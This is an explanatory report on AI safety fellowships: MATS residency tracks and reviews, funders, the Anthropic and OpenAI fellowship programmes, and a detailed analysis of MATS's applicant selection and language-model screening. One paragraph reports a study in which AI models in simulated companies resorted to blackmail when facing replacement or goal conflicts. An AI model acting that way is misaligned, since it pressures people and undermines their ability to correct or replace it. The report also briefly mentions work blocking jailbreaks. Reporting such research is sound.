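Anchor residents stay for one to two years and work much like staff researchers at a research institute. MATS is looking for people who already know AI safety well, have a research programme without an obvious home, and want to expand it without becoming managers. Residents first develop their plan with MATS staff and outside advisors, then have wide latitude to follow it. From the second block, they check in with a peer every two weeks. MATS especially wants residents to tackle the main problems in alignment directly, though it is open to other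 ways of reducing catastrophic risks.

Incubation lasts 6 to 24 months and is for individuals or teams who want to start a new research agenda, and possibly an organisation to pursue it. Applicants write a plan for the first 90 days, including what evidence would make them change or stop the project. MATS also requires a governance and publication plan that covers how residents will handle findings that someone could misuse. At the end of the first block, residents attend a Funding Evaluation Workshop. MATS then helps them either raise money and launch, or close the project down in an orderly way.

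The three tracks overlap, and MATS recommends all of them to people who want to develop an agenda further and then build an organisation around it. It suggests that people who mainly lack money or compute consider a grant instead.

### How MATS will review residents' work

Each resident follows an individual timetable, but the review cycle is the same on every track. MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard* sets it out in these steps:

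1. Within two weeks of starting, the resident and MATS staff agree an Individual Onboarding Plan. It covers the schedule of research blocks, the requirements of the track, the support the resident needs and, where relevant, ethics approval for research on people.
2. The resident works through a research block, which typically lasts 12 weeks. Advisors don't supervise the work from day to day, and residents decide when to share it or ask for comments.
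3. At the end of the block, the resident submits a Milestone Package. This summarises the work and the evidence it produced, and sets objectives for the next block.
4. A Research Evaluation Panel, made up of MATS staff and the programme's advisors, reviews the package. The panel wants evidence it can examine and doesn't rely on a written update alone. MATS uses the review to decide what support and resources the resident needs next.
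5. The resident starts another block, and the cycle repeats. Anchor residents who are making strong progress at 12 months enter an Independence Pathway Review, which gives them detailed feedback to guide the following year.
6. After the Residency, MATS provides 4 to 8 weeks of light research management so that people can complete unfinished work and prepare for their next step.

A resident goes through about two panel reviews in a six-month stay and about eight in a two-year stay. An Anchor resident will have had roughly four by the 12-month review.

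MATS calls its advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight". They don't supervise residents between reviews, but they sit on the review panel and may recommend whether MATS should continue its support, which gives them some power over residents. Anyone who receives an offer should ask whether a poor review, including the one at 12 months, can end the salary early, and how much notice MATS would give. MATS's launch announcement presents Anchor as a two-year role, but its description of the track lists one to two years, so some residents may leave after the first year.

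The 12-week cycle also doesn't fit well with the research MATS wants. The Residency is for questions that take years to produce results, and MATS says it doesn't want an "arbitrary cadence of writing" to distract Anchor residents. Yet they have to show a panel evidence of progress four times a year. A resident working on a hard theoretical problem might have little to show after 12 weeks and could be tempted to add a small experiment to have a result in time.

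Regular reviews can show a resident early that an idea has a flaw, and they let MATS move compute to projects that need it. MATS says it wants residents to take risks, even when the results differ from what they expected. Reviews every 12 weeks are reasonable if the panel accepts a well-documented failure or a sharper question as progress.

Nobody has gone through this cycle yet. The first application window closes on October 31, 2026, and MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* lists interviews and paid work tests for the first week of December. The first residents will start in early 2027, so they should reach their first reviews that spring, and a two-year residency can't finish before early 2029. The papers and organisations MATS mentions when advertising the Residency came out of its earlier programmes. They are evidence that MATS can support short, mentored projects, but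 managing experienced researchers for two years is a different job.

### Who can get these posts

The table lists the posts from the least to the most independent.

| Post | Length | Pay | Who chooses the work | Experience needed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, empirical stream | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Fellow and mentor, after the host pitches projects | Strong Python, basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety |
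| LawAI Research Scholar | 1 year | $100,000 to $140,000 | Scholar, within LawAI's research directions and sometimes at clients' request | Legal background, typically with a graduate degree |
| GovAI Research Scholar | 1 year | £75,000 to £103,500 in London, $100,000 to $165,000 in Washington | Scholar, with a supervisor | Some relevant expertise, typically a graduate degree or professional experience |
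| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | Resident, with a review about every 12 weeks | A substantial body of work, published or not |
| Constellation Visiting Fellowship | 3 to 6 months | No stipend, but housing, travel and meals | Fellow, or the fellow's employer | Already working full-time in the field |

Astra's empirical stream is the most realistic choice for a good early-career programmer. Constellation says that Astra fellows don't need prior experience in AI safety and that many of its most impactful fellows came from neighbouring fields, though some mentors prefer people with advanced knowledge. The strategy stream is harder to enter from outside the field, because Constellation expects some prior engagement with AI safety. It lists MATS alumni among suitable junior applicants, and suggests that mid-career professionals might have got their grounding at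 ERA or Pivotal.

The scholar posts at GovAI and LawAI are also open to people near the start of their careers, but usually not to complete beginners. GovAI has no educational requirements and has hired talented scholars with little experience, but it says the most promising candidates typically have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience. It also looks for some familiarity with AI governance. A recent law graduate has a better chance at LawAI, where a legal background matters more and scholars can start with close guidance.

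According to the launch announcement, the MATS Residency is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, and Bridge is not for people who are new to research. But MATS says that Residency applicants don't need a PhD, a long list of publications or a background in AI safety. An engineer whose best work is confidential can apply, because referees can vouch for it, and so can an epidemiologist who hasn't studied AI. Both have already done serious work, which a new graduate usually hasn't.

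Location and visas exclude some people who have the required experience. GovAI can sponsor UK visas but supports US ones only in exceptional cases. LawAI allows scholars to work remotely and may be able to help with a visa. Astra fellows normally have to be in Berkeley, though those already in the UK can use the LISA office in London. MATS offers visa support and up to $25,000 for relocation, including eligible costs for a partner and dependent children. Only a third of the Residency is in person, so parents with a strong enough record to get in should find it easier than most of the three-month programmes.

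Someone who has just finished the short fellowship at MATS would usually do better to apply for its extension, because they could use the extra months with a mentor to produce the body of work that the Residency requires.

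## Who pays for the fellowships, and how do those run by AI companies differ?

Philanthropists pay for most of the independent fellowships, and a single funder, Coefficient Giving, provides much of the money. AI companies pay for their own fellowships. Anthropic's pays a much higher stipend than the independent programmes do, and its fellows work on the company's research priorities.

### The main funders

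Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, the organization gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. That is nearly three-quarters of the total from all the funders listed, though many of the digest's figures are best guesses.

MATS depends on this funder even more heavily. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation Tuna and Moskovitz started, gave $20.0 million of this, or 96%. In 2024, Coefficient Giving gave 65% of the $6.2 million total.

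The 2024 figure probably understates Open Philanthropy's share. MATS's list leaves out a grant of $2,381,609 that Open Philanthropy made to another organisation in May 2024 for two MATS cohorts, according to its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. The list includes $1.5 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had managed MATS's money before MATS became a separate charity. Some of that could have come from earlier Open Philanthropy grants.

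The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much smaller. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $34.33 million in grants to fellowships and many other kinds of organisation. Twelve evaluators estimated how useful additional money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn specified how much to defer to each evaluator. An algorithm combined these judgements, and he could adjust the results.

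The table shows some grants from both funders. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* describes the first grant. The information on the grants to ERA and to LISA, the shared London office, comes from Open Philanthropy's grants database.

| Funder | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | MATS, for two cohorts | $3,382,029 | June 2024 |
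| Open Philanthropy | ERA, for its AI fellowships | $2,344,072 | 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy | LISA, general support | $1,647,005 | 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | PIBBSS, general support | $1,014,000, including a matching pledge of $994,000 | 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | GovAI, general support | $756,000, including a matching pledge of $696,000 | 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | MATS, general support | $289,000 | 2025 |

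The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly to make organisations less dependent on its grants. An organisation has to raise money from other donors to claim a pledge, so PIBBSS could count on only about $20,000 of its million dollars without them.

Mowshowitz (2025), one of the fund's evaluators, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he gave talent programmes low priority because he expected other funders to support them. This may be one reason the fund recommended so little for MATS. If several evaluators reasoned this way, they left fellowships more dependent on Coefficient Giving.

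### What one fellow costs

In an appeal for donations from about 2023–24, MATS said it cost approximately $35,000, excluding staff time, to take one fellow through the whole programme in a cohort of 60. MATS was raising money for expenses including stipends, housing, office rent, food, computing, events and travel.

MATS then had eight full-time employees and ran two cohorts a year. Assuming each employee cost $150,000 a year, staff would add $600,000 per cohort, or $10,000 per fellow, bringing the full cost to about $45,000 per fellow. That total would be about $42,000 if each employee cost $100,000, and about $48,000 if each cost $200,000.

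Adding a fellow to a cohort costs less because MATS has already paid for much of the staff and organisation. Donors to the appeal funded the equivalent of 8.5 extra places in winter 2023–24, at $22,400 each. MATS expected an extra place in summer 2024 to cost $24,400.

A fellow probably costs far more today. In winter 2027, a technical fellow who spends the full MATS compute budget will receive about $67,000 in stipend and compute over 12 weeks. That figure excludes housing, meals, office space and staff.

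Pivotal's programme is cheaper. For the cohort recruited in late 2025, the stipend, housing support and minimum compute budget came to between £10,500 and £12,500 per fellow for nine weeks, excluding travel, meals, desks and staff. About 70% of recent fellows continued into fully funded extensions, so the average cost per fellow, including extensions, was considerably higher.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

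Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started its programme as a pilot in 2025. It planned to pair 10 to 15 fellows with its researchers for six months and wanted each fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The pilot was aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. Fellows worked full-time with Anthropic's researchers but were not officially employees.

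Anthropic's programme now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part. Applications for the January 2027 cohort are open until October 18, 2026. Anthropic researchers pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose one and develop it with their mentor. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for compute, the same as in Astra's empirical stream.

Anthropic's listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts offers a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the US, £2,310 in the UK and 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page lists the same rates. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the US total at a little more than $65,000 for the four months. The weekly rate is 2.4 times what MATS will pay this winter, although MATS also covers housing. In London, Anthropic pays about twice as much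 per week as LASR Labs. Anthropic may have changed the amount for January, which applicants can check in the current job listing.

Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, the interfaces that outside customers use to access a company's models. They can use shared offices in Berkeley or London, or work remotely from the US, the UK or Canada. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so someone without the right to work in one of these countries has a better chance with an independent programme that sponsors them.

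The Anthropic Fellows Program now covers more than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Work on performance or reinforcement learning could help Anthropic build more capable models without making them safer, so applicants who want to do safety research need to check the track.

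### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's pilot runs for almost five months, from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work at Constellation in Berkeley or remotely. Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the program.

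The priority areas for OpenAI's fellowship include robustness, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents and severe forms of misuse. OpenAI also invited applications from people in social science and human-computer interaction. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, support for compute and API credits, but have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI didn't state the size of the stipend in its announcement and referred applicants to the application form.

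Other companies support outside researchers. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), Google and Google DeepMind place students and fellows on research teams for several months, though they don't always describe the work as safety research. Microsoft and Meta fund outside research through grants, academic partnerships and residency-style programmes.

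### How company and independent programmes compare

| | Independent programmes | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | From a mentor's project to the fellow's own proposal | Projects that Anthropic mentors pitch | Research in OpenAI's priority areas, with an OpenAI mentor |
| Models | Usually open or public models | Mainly open-source models and public APIs | API credits, no internal access |
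| Publication | Usually encouraged, with terms that vary | A public output is the aim | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output |
| Route to a job | Contacts at several organisations | Possible offer from Anthropic, no guarantee | No job offer promised in the announcement |

A fellow's freedom to choose a topic depends as much on the programme as on who pays for it. Mentors pitch the projects in some independent programmes too. GovAI's research track and ERA leave more room for a fellow's own idea, so they are a better place to start for someone who wants to study a subject that no AI company has made a priority.

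Company fellows have little or no advantage in access to unreleased models. Independent researchers can use the same public APIs, and AI companies pay for some of that use. Google gave MATS credits worth about $100,000 in November 2025, and in March 2026 OpenAI gave it access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding tool Codex, worth an estimated $120,000. These gifts are much smaller than the $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Company fellowships do offer regular contact with people who know the company's models well, and Anthropic's also provides a lot of money.

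Both companies want fellows to produce research that others can use. But neither promises in its programme description that fellows may publish without its approval, a promise LawAI makes to its Academic Fellows. Anyone who receives a company offer may want to ask who reviews papers, how long the review can take, and whether the company can stop publication.

Anthropic's fellows have published results that reflect badly on AI developers. In one project, they tested 16 advanced models in simulated companies, and models from several developers resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. This is good evidence that Anthropic allows fellows to publish some uncomfortable findings. It doesn't show whether the company has discouraged other such work, because outsiders probably wouldn't hear about a project that stopped early.

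One fellow at Anthropic developed a fast way to block new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and the company made the work a key part of its protections for released models. Anthropic also uses its programme to recruit. It lists interest in a full-time role as a sign that an applicant is a good fit, and more than 35% of past fellows later joined the company. This is a strong reason for someone who wants to work at Anthropic to choose its programme. A fellow who would rather work for a regulator or an independent institute may find more useful contacts at MATS or GovAI.

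### Does dependence on funders and companies narrow the research?

Critics could worry that programmes avoid subjects their main funder doesn't like. They could also worry that fellows choose work that will please a company, because its employees supervise them and it may later hire them.

One funder supplied almost all of MATS's cash in 2025 and also supports ERA and LISA, which hosts several other programmes. AI companies supply mentors to independent programmes as well as to their own. For example, Nina Panickssery, a mentor at both MATS and SPAR, is also on Anthropic's list of potential mentors. Constellation runs Astra, manages applications for Anthropic's fellowship and provides workspace for OpenAI's fellows, so company and independent programmes are not fully separate.

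This may have changed what fellows study, but that is conjecture. Mowshowitz, an experienced grant evaluator, argues that having to keep justifying one's work to funders has a "severe warping effect" on research, but this is an opinion about grants in general, and he doesn't measure the effect on fellowships. A good test would compare the projects fellows wanted to do when they applied with those they completed, and check whether the changes brought them closer to what funders or employers wanted. Even then, some fellows would have changed direction because a mentor convinced them their first idea was bad.

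One reply to concerns about funders' influence is that funders don't choose the projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives MATS general support, and Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants paid for whole cohorts. For winter 2024–25, MATS asked 12 advisors to rate prospective mentors. It normally accepted those with an average rating of at least seven out of ten, and took some with lower ratings to keep the research varied. The mentors then selected fellows, who often chose their own projects. Several decisions therefore separated donors from projects. But the advisors included people from AI companies' safety teams and from grant-making organisations, so the selection was only partly independent of companies and funders.

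Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund also disagree, which helps preserve some variety in what gets funded even when all the money comes from one person. In 2025 the fund divided them into a main group of six and two specialised groups of three, one focused on fairness and the other on freedom. The main group recommended nothing for AI Safety Camp, whose entire $200,000 recommendation came from the freedom group. MATS got all of its $289,000 from the main group. The main group did not necessarily think AI Safety Camp was worthless, since applicants were competing for limited money.

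Programmes also bring in mentors from outside the companies. Pivotal has had mentors from Redwood Research and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as well as from Google DeepMind. MATS acknowledges that fellows might defer too much to their mentors, so it encourages them to "own" their projects, houses people from different streams together, and has required each fellow to explain in a research plan which threat the project addresses and how it would help. Several fellows have changed mentors when their interests diverged, which shows that fellows can sometimes act on a disagreement. These precautions are sensible, but they do less about career incentives, because a fellow who wants a job at a particular company still has a reason to choose work it values.

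Relying on one funder is a more certain problem for a programme's finances. If Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had halved their 2025 donations to MATS, MATS would have lost about $10 million, more than eleven times what all its other cash donors gave that year. It would probably have had to cut places, even if the funder had no objection to its research.

AI safety funding is coming from a wider range of donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving's share will fall to little more than half in 2026, even though its giving will rise to about $1 billion. Some of the new money still has close ties to existing donors or AI companies. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund. The OpenAI Foundation, which may give about $250 million this year, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Mowshowitz also expects substantial donations from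 OpenAI and Anthropic employees as they become able to sell their shares. These donors could make fellowships less vulnerable to a decision by Coefficient Giving, but programmes that want to be independent of AI companies would have to check where each donor's wealth comes from.

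## How are fellows chosen, and does the selection work?

Programmes usually choose fellows with an application form, followed by some combination of references, tests, written questions from mentors and an interview. MATS made offers to 5.7% of its applicants for summer 2026. Its process seems reasonably good at finding people mentors want to work with, but there is little evidence that it predicts which of them will do the best research.

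### The usual steps

MATS estimated that its general application form for summer 2026 would take one to two hours. Applicants who passed this stage then went through reference checks, coding tests, work tests or interviews, depending on the streams they chose. MATS sends referees a form with questions, so they don't have to write a letter.

A successful applicant for the autumn 2026 cohort describes these steps in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. The applicant first submitted a CV, two essays and contact details for referees. A week later they reached the second stage and had about a week to take two tests and answer questions from each stream. The coding test was mostly about writing good evaluations of a language model's output. The other test assessed research taste, or judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Applicants read about a fictional situation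 involving AI, proposed explanations for it and decided what to investigate first.

One applicant applied to nine streams, answering 14 questions in about 4,500 words. Eight streams rejected them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, interviewed them for 25 minutes. The applicant presented a paper they had received the day before, discussed their own research ideas, and got an offer within a few days. They had no machine learning experience on their CV and apparently did worse than most on the coding test. But they had already written papers in mathematics and automated planning, and they thought their essay was probably the main reason for the interview.

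Some mentors prefer to choose fellows through a trial. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda opened applications for his summer 2026 stream early to leave time for one. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 people would join a five-week online programme in February and March, and only some of them would continue to the main fellowship. MATS's first participants went through a similar trial in 2021. A mentor learns more from watching someone do research for five weeks than from reading an essay about it, but the people who don't continue have given up much more time.

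Programmes also match fellows with mentors at different points. An applicant to MATS must be accepted into a particular mentorship stream, whereas ERA chooses its fellows before it finds them mentors.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis dated May 10, gives the most detailed figures on selection at any of these programmes. It covers five MATS cohorts in 31 parts and draws on detailed application records. Its notes refer to CLAUDE.md, a file programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did some of the work.

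MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants, which is consistent with the 5.7% in the analysis. Its Summer 2026 page gives a similar cohort size and describes admissions in several stages, but doesn't mention the analysis or any grading by a language model. The overall numbers are probably about right, but the analysis is the only source for the details of the scoring.

The table shows the figures in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one part of the analysis.

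| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Considered further by at least one stream, for example with a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

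In the first stage, a language model screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. In the second, a language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and MATS used the scores to decide who could apply to individual streams. This second stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other step. Mentors then reviewed the applications to their own streams and ranked the people they wanted. The 63 ranked applicants who got no offer went on a waiting list.

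This was the first time MATS had reviewed applications centrally. In most earlier cohorts, each stream reviewed its own applications, which would have been hard to sustain as numbers grew. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 878 completed applications three cohorts earlier, well under half the number for summer 2026.

The count of 804 at mentor review is uncertain. The analyst writes that about the top 600 advanced, but the figure for people who applied to streams is 1,059 in another part of the analysis. Some of the difference could come from people who advanced without reaching the required score. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three ways they could do so.

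One of these routes was for people who had done well on the coding test. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors ranked five of the 14 people who advanced this way and none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that the score missed some people mentors would have liked.

Offer rates also varied by track. MATS made offers to 6.4% of applicants who chose the empirical track, 5.4% for technical governance, 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, and an offer counts towards every track the person picked, so the rates are only a rough guide to which track is easiest to enter.

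The autumn applicant spent 35 to 40 hours applying, but thought that someone similar could do it in 24, with 2 hours for the form, 4 for tests, 12 for stream questions and 6 for interview preparation. If each of the 804 people at mentor review in summer had spent 18 hours on the form, tests and stream questions, the total would have been about 14,500 hours, or 115 for every offer. The applicant advised applying to three to five streams and writing better answers.

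### Admission rates in other cohorts and programmes

MATS was about as selective the year before. Its *Summer 2025* page reports 98 fellows, and the unsigned analysis lists 1,454 completed applications for what appears to be the same cohort, which would make the admission rate 6.7%. Counting people who started an application but didn't finish it would lower the rate, so programmes' rates are comparable only if they count applicants the same way.

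The first AI Safety Camp, in 2018, accepted 78% of its applicants. The field was much smaller then, so the contrast with MATS reflects growing competition more than a difference in standards. Pivotal and ARENA take far fewer people than MATS, but either could be easier or harder to get into, depending on how many apply.

A rejection from one programme is also weak evidence of how an applicant will do at the next. The autumn applicant got into MATS after Astra and OpenAI's fellowship had both rejected them. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before, and that they did better than first-time applicants, mostly because they passed the earlier stages at a higher rate. Some had presumably improved, but people who came close the first time may also be more likely to try again.

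### How the empirical track scored applicants

The empirical track was by far the largest, with 1,683 applicants. Its score combined marks for research skills, technical execution and soft skills:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average:

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

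MATS also scaled the research mark by how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams. Applicants with directly relevant experience kept the full mark, those with adjacent experience kept 85% of it, and those with distant experience kept 60%.

Take an invented applicant with marks out of ten: 8 for research, 7 for machine learning, 6 for software, 9 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills. (The real scores ran from 0 to 4.) Their mark for technical execution is 0.50 × 7 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.20 × 9 = 7.1. The total then depends on the relevance of their research:

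| Research experience | Adjusted research mark | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.0 | 4.00 + 2.485 + 0.90 | 7.39 |
| Adjacent | 6.8 | 3.40 + 2.485 + 0.90 | 6.79 |
| Distant | 4.8 | 2.40 + 2.485 + 0.90 | 5.79 |

The score depends heavily on how relevant an applicant's experience is. With only distantly relevant experience, this applicant would need ten out of ten in machine learning, software, mathematics and soft skills to reach the 7.40 scored by their counterpart with directly relevant experience. An extra mark in mathematics adds 0.07 to the total, compared with 0.50 for an extra mark in directly relevant research.

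That fits poorly with MATS's winter 2027 announcement, in which MATS says it looks for "talent that traditional pipelines might overlook" and welcomes technical researchers without machine learning experience. A physicist with an excellent research record could lose 40% of their research mark under this formula. Some discount may be reasonable, since a 12-week project leaves little time to learn a new field, but a programme that wants outsiders should at least check how many of them it loses this way.

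MATS set the weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* tested them on 480 people at mentor review and found that weighting all five marks equally predicted mentors' rankings just as well. Weights fitted to the data did slightly better and gave the machine learning mark no weight. Fitted weights nearly always look good on the data used to fit them, so this result is a reason to re-examine the machine learning mark but not yet to drop it.

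### Whom mentors chose

The analyst used a statistic called the AUC to measure how well the score predicted mentors' rankings. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 among all empirical applicants. But MATS had used the score to decide which applicants mentors could see, so most low-scoring applicants could not be ranked. Among the applicants mentors did see, the AUC was 0.68. The score therefore helped somewhat in predicting mentors' choices, though mentors often preferred a lower-scoring applicant to a higher-scoring one.

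The research-taste test did about as well. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it. Mentors ranked 47% of those who scored in the top tier and 12% of those who scored in the bottom tier. Adding the test to the score improved predictions a little, but the improvement may have been due to chance.

Mentors were also more likely to rank applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of these applicants and 7.2% of the others. Such a referee may know more about what the work requires. But people with contacts in the field also tend to have more relevant experience, so the difference isn't all due to the reference.

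These results show which applicants mentors preferred before the programme began. Mentors could see references and some of the other information when they ranked applicants, so a signal can predict the rankings simply because mentors trust it.

### How fellows performed

A better test is how MATS's mentors later rated each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The analysis appeared before mentors had rated the summer 2026 cohort, so it could compare applications with performance only in earlier cohorts. The summer cohort finished in August, so MATS should now be able to check its new score in the same way.

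Fellows who scored higher on the coding test did not get better ratings from their mentors. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined three cohorts that took the same commercial test. Scores predicted admission fairly well, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78, but their correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

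All the application features together did somewhat better. They included education, the coding score and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' marks for things like research independence and publications. According to *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings, where 100% would mean MATS could calculate every fellow's rating from the application form.

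The analyst writes that the models explained less than 25% of the variance in every cohort, but the reported figures for two of the three cohorts are 34% and 26%. Those two figures probably overstate the models' real predictive power, because each calculation included only 55 to 67 fellows, and a model with many features will fit some of the noise in a small group. If the later models used nine features, as their description suggests, nine random features would have explained about 14% and 17% of the variance on average.

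### Why judging only admitted people hides some of the effect

MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, which tends to weaken the correlations. Applicants' coding scores vary widely, but if most fellows have high scores, the small differences between those scores can't explain much of the variation in their performance. Similarly, height predicts basketball ability much less well among professionals than in the general population, because nearly all professionals are tall.

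The effect can be large. If a test had a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admitted the top 5.7% on that test alone, the correlation among those admitted would be only about 0.21, assuming both measures were normally distributed. MATS also used other information, so the reduction for its coding test should be smaller.

Selection can even make a useful test look harmful. Someone with a poor coding score gets in only if something else about them is impressive, such as an excellent paper, and that strength also helps them do well in the programme. Among fellows, the weaker coders may therefore perform as well as or better than the stronger ones, even if coding ability helps everyone.

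The analyst recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The evidence supports ignoring the test when choosing between two strong candidates, but it doesn't show that MATS could admit people who can't program, because nobody has seen how they would have performed. MATS still gave autumn applicants a coding test, though a different one. MATS could find out how well a test predicts performance by admitting a few randomly chosen applicants who narrowly missed the required score and comparing their ratings with those of the other fellows.

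A comparison with an outside test has the same problem. Applicants to the stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI took a five-hour engineering test that MATS did not design. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only +0.05 between the test results and MATS's own score among the 87 people who completed the test. All of them had already passed several rounds of selection, and with so few people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to +0.26.

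Mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything, so the four ratings mostly reflect one general impression. After MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, its recommendations included standardised evaluations by mentors.

*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts, even though the program changed its selection process and admitted more people. The analyst takes this to mean that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. That may be right, but mentors may also judge fellows against others they have recently supervised, which would keep the average flat even if fellows were improving.

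### Is screening by language models fair?

The first two stages removed 1,399 of the 2,203 applicants (64%) before mentors reviewed them for a stream. Language models graded both stages. They apply the same criteria to every application, and careful reading by people would take months of staff time. But if no person checked the grades, a systematic mistake could have consistently excluded one kind of applicant.

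The language model also advised streams on individual applicants. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended advancing 97.7% of the applicants whom streams went on to rank. But it recommended advancing people in 91% of all cases, so a high figure was likely anyway. Only 3.0% of its recommendations to advance someone led to a ranking. Streams could also see the advice before deciding. The comparison leaves out people whom MATS had already rejected, so it can't show whether the earlier stages were fair.

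MATS bans applicants from using language models in any part of the application unless a particular test allows it, monitors for their use and may disqualify people who break the rule. The ban makes sense because an essay written by a chatbot reveals little about an applicant's thinking, but it is hard to enforce because detection tools make mistakes. One tool flagged at least one answer by 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%), according to *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*. The analyst warns that people writing in a second language may be flagged because they used software to correct their English.

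On the essay question with the most responses, mentors later ranked 5.1% of applicants whose text the tool flagged and 9.7% of those whose text looked fully human. Reviewers may have marked down flagged essays, or the essays may have been worse. About half of MATS fellows are international, so it would be worth checking whether the tool flags non-native speakers more often. MATS could then talk to flagged applicants before rejecting them because of the flag.

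MATS found stronger evidence of misuse in the research-taste test, where it labelled 24 people as having cheated with AI tools. Their average score was almost the same as the top tier's, but mentors ranked only three of them. A take-home test can evidently reward AI use, so programmes that rely on one need an interview or some other way to check the result.

According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS also scored applicants from 0 to 100 on how closely their ordering of AI risks matched a reference ordering. This could identify people who have thought seriously about the field, but it could equally penalise serious thinkers who disagree with the reference. That is a poor way to choose researchers in a field with so many open disputes. Asking applicants to defend their ordering would be fairer.

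The performance data give little support for the analyst's suggestion to tell reviewers which applicants have a referee at an AI safety organisation. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, in the one cohort with suitable data, fellows with such a referee got slightly higher ratings, but knowing about the referee did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores. Highlighting these referees would mostly help people who already know someone in the field.

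The evidence on gender is more reassuring. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that in summer 2026, among applicants who gave their gender, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women succeeded. A gap this small could easily be chance, and women had the higher rate in two of the three previous cohorts. The data on race are too sparse to support a conclusion. Equal success rates by gender or race wouldn't prove that the grading was fair, since one group might have had stronger applications. MATS could test the grading directly by having people regrade a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the language model's marks.

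## How does mentorship work?

Most fellows have a main mentor who helps them settle on a project and meets them about once a week. At MATS, fellows may also tell a research manager about problems they would hide from their mentor. MATS fellows in 2023 and early 2024 rated their mentors about eight out of ten on average, but a few had mentors who were rarely involved or wanted a different kind of work.

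### Three ways to get a project

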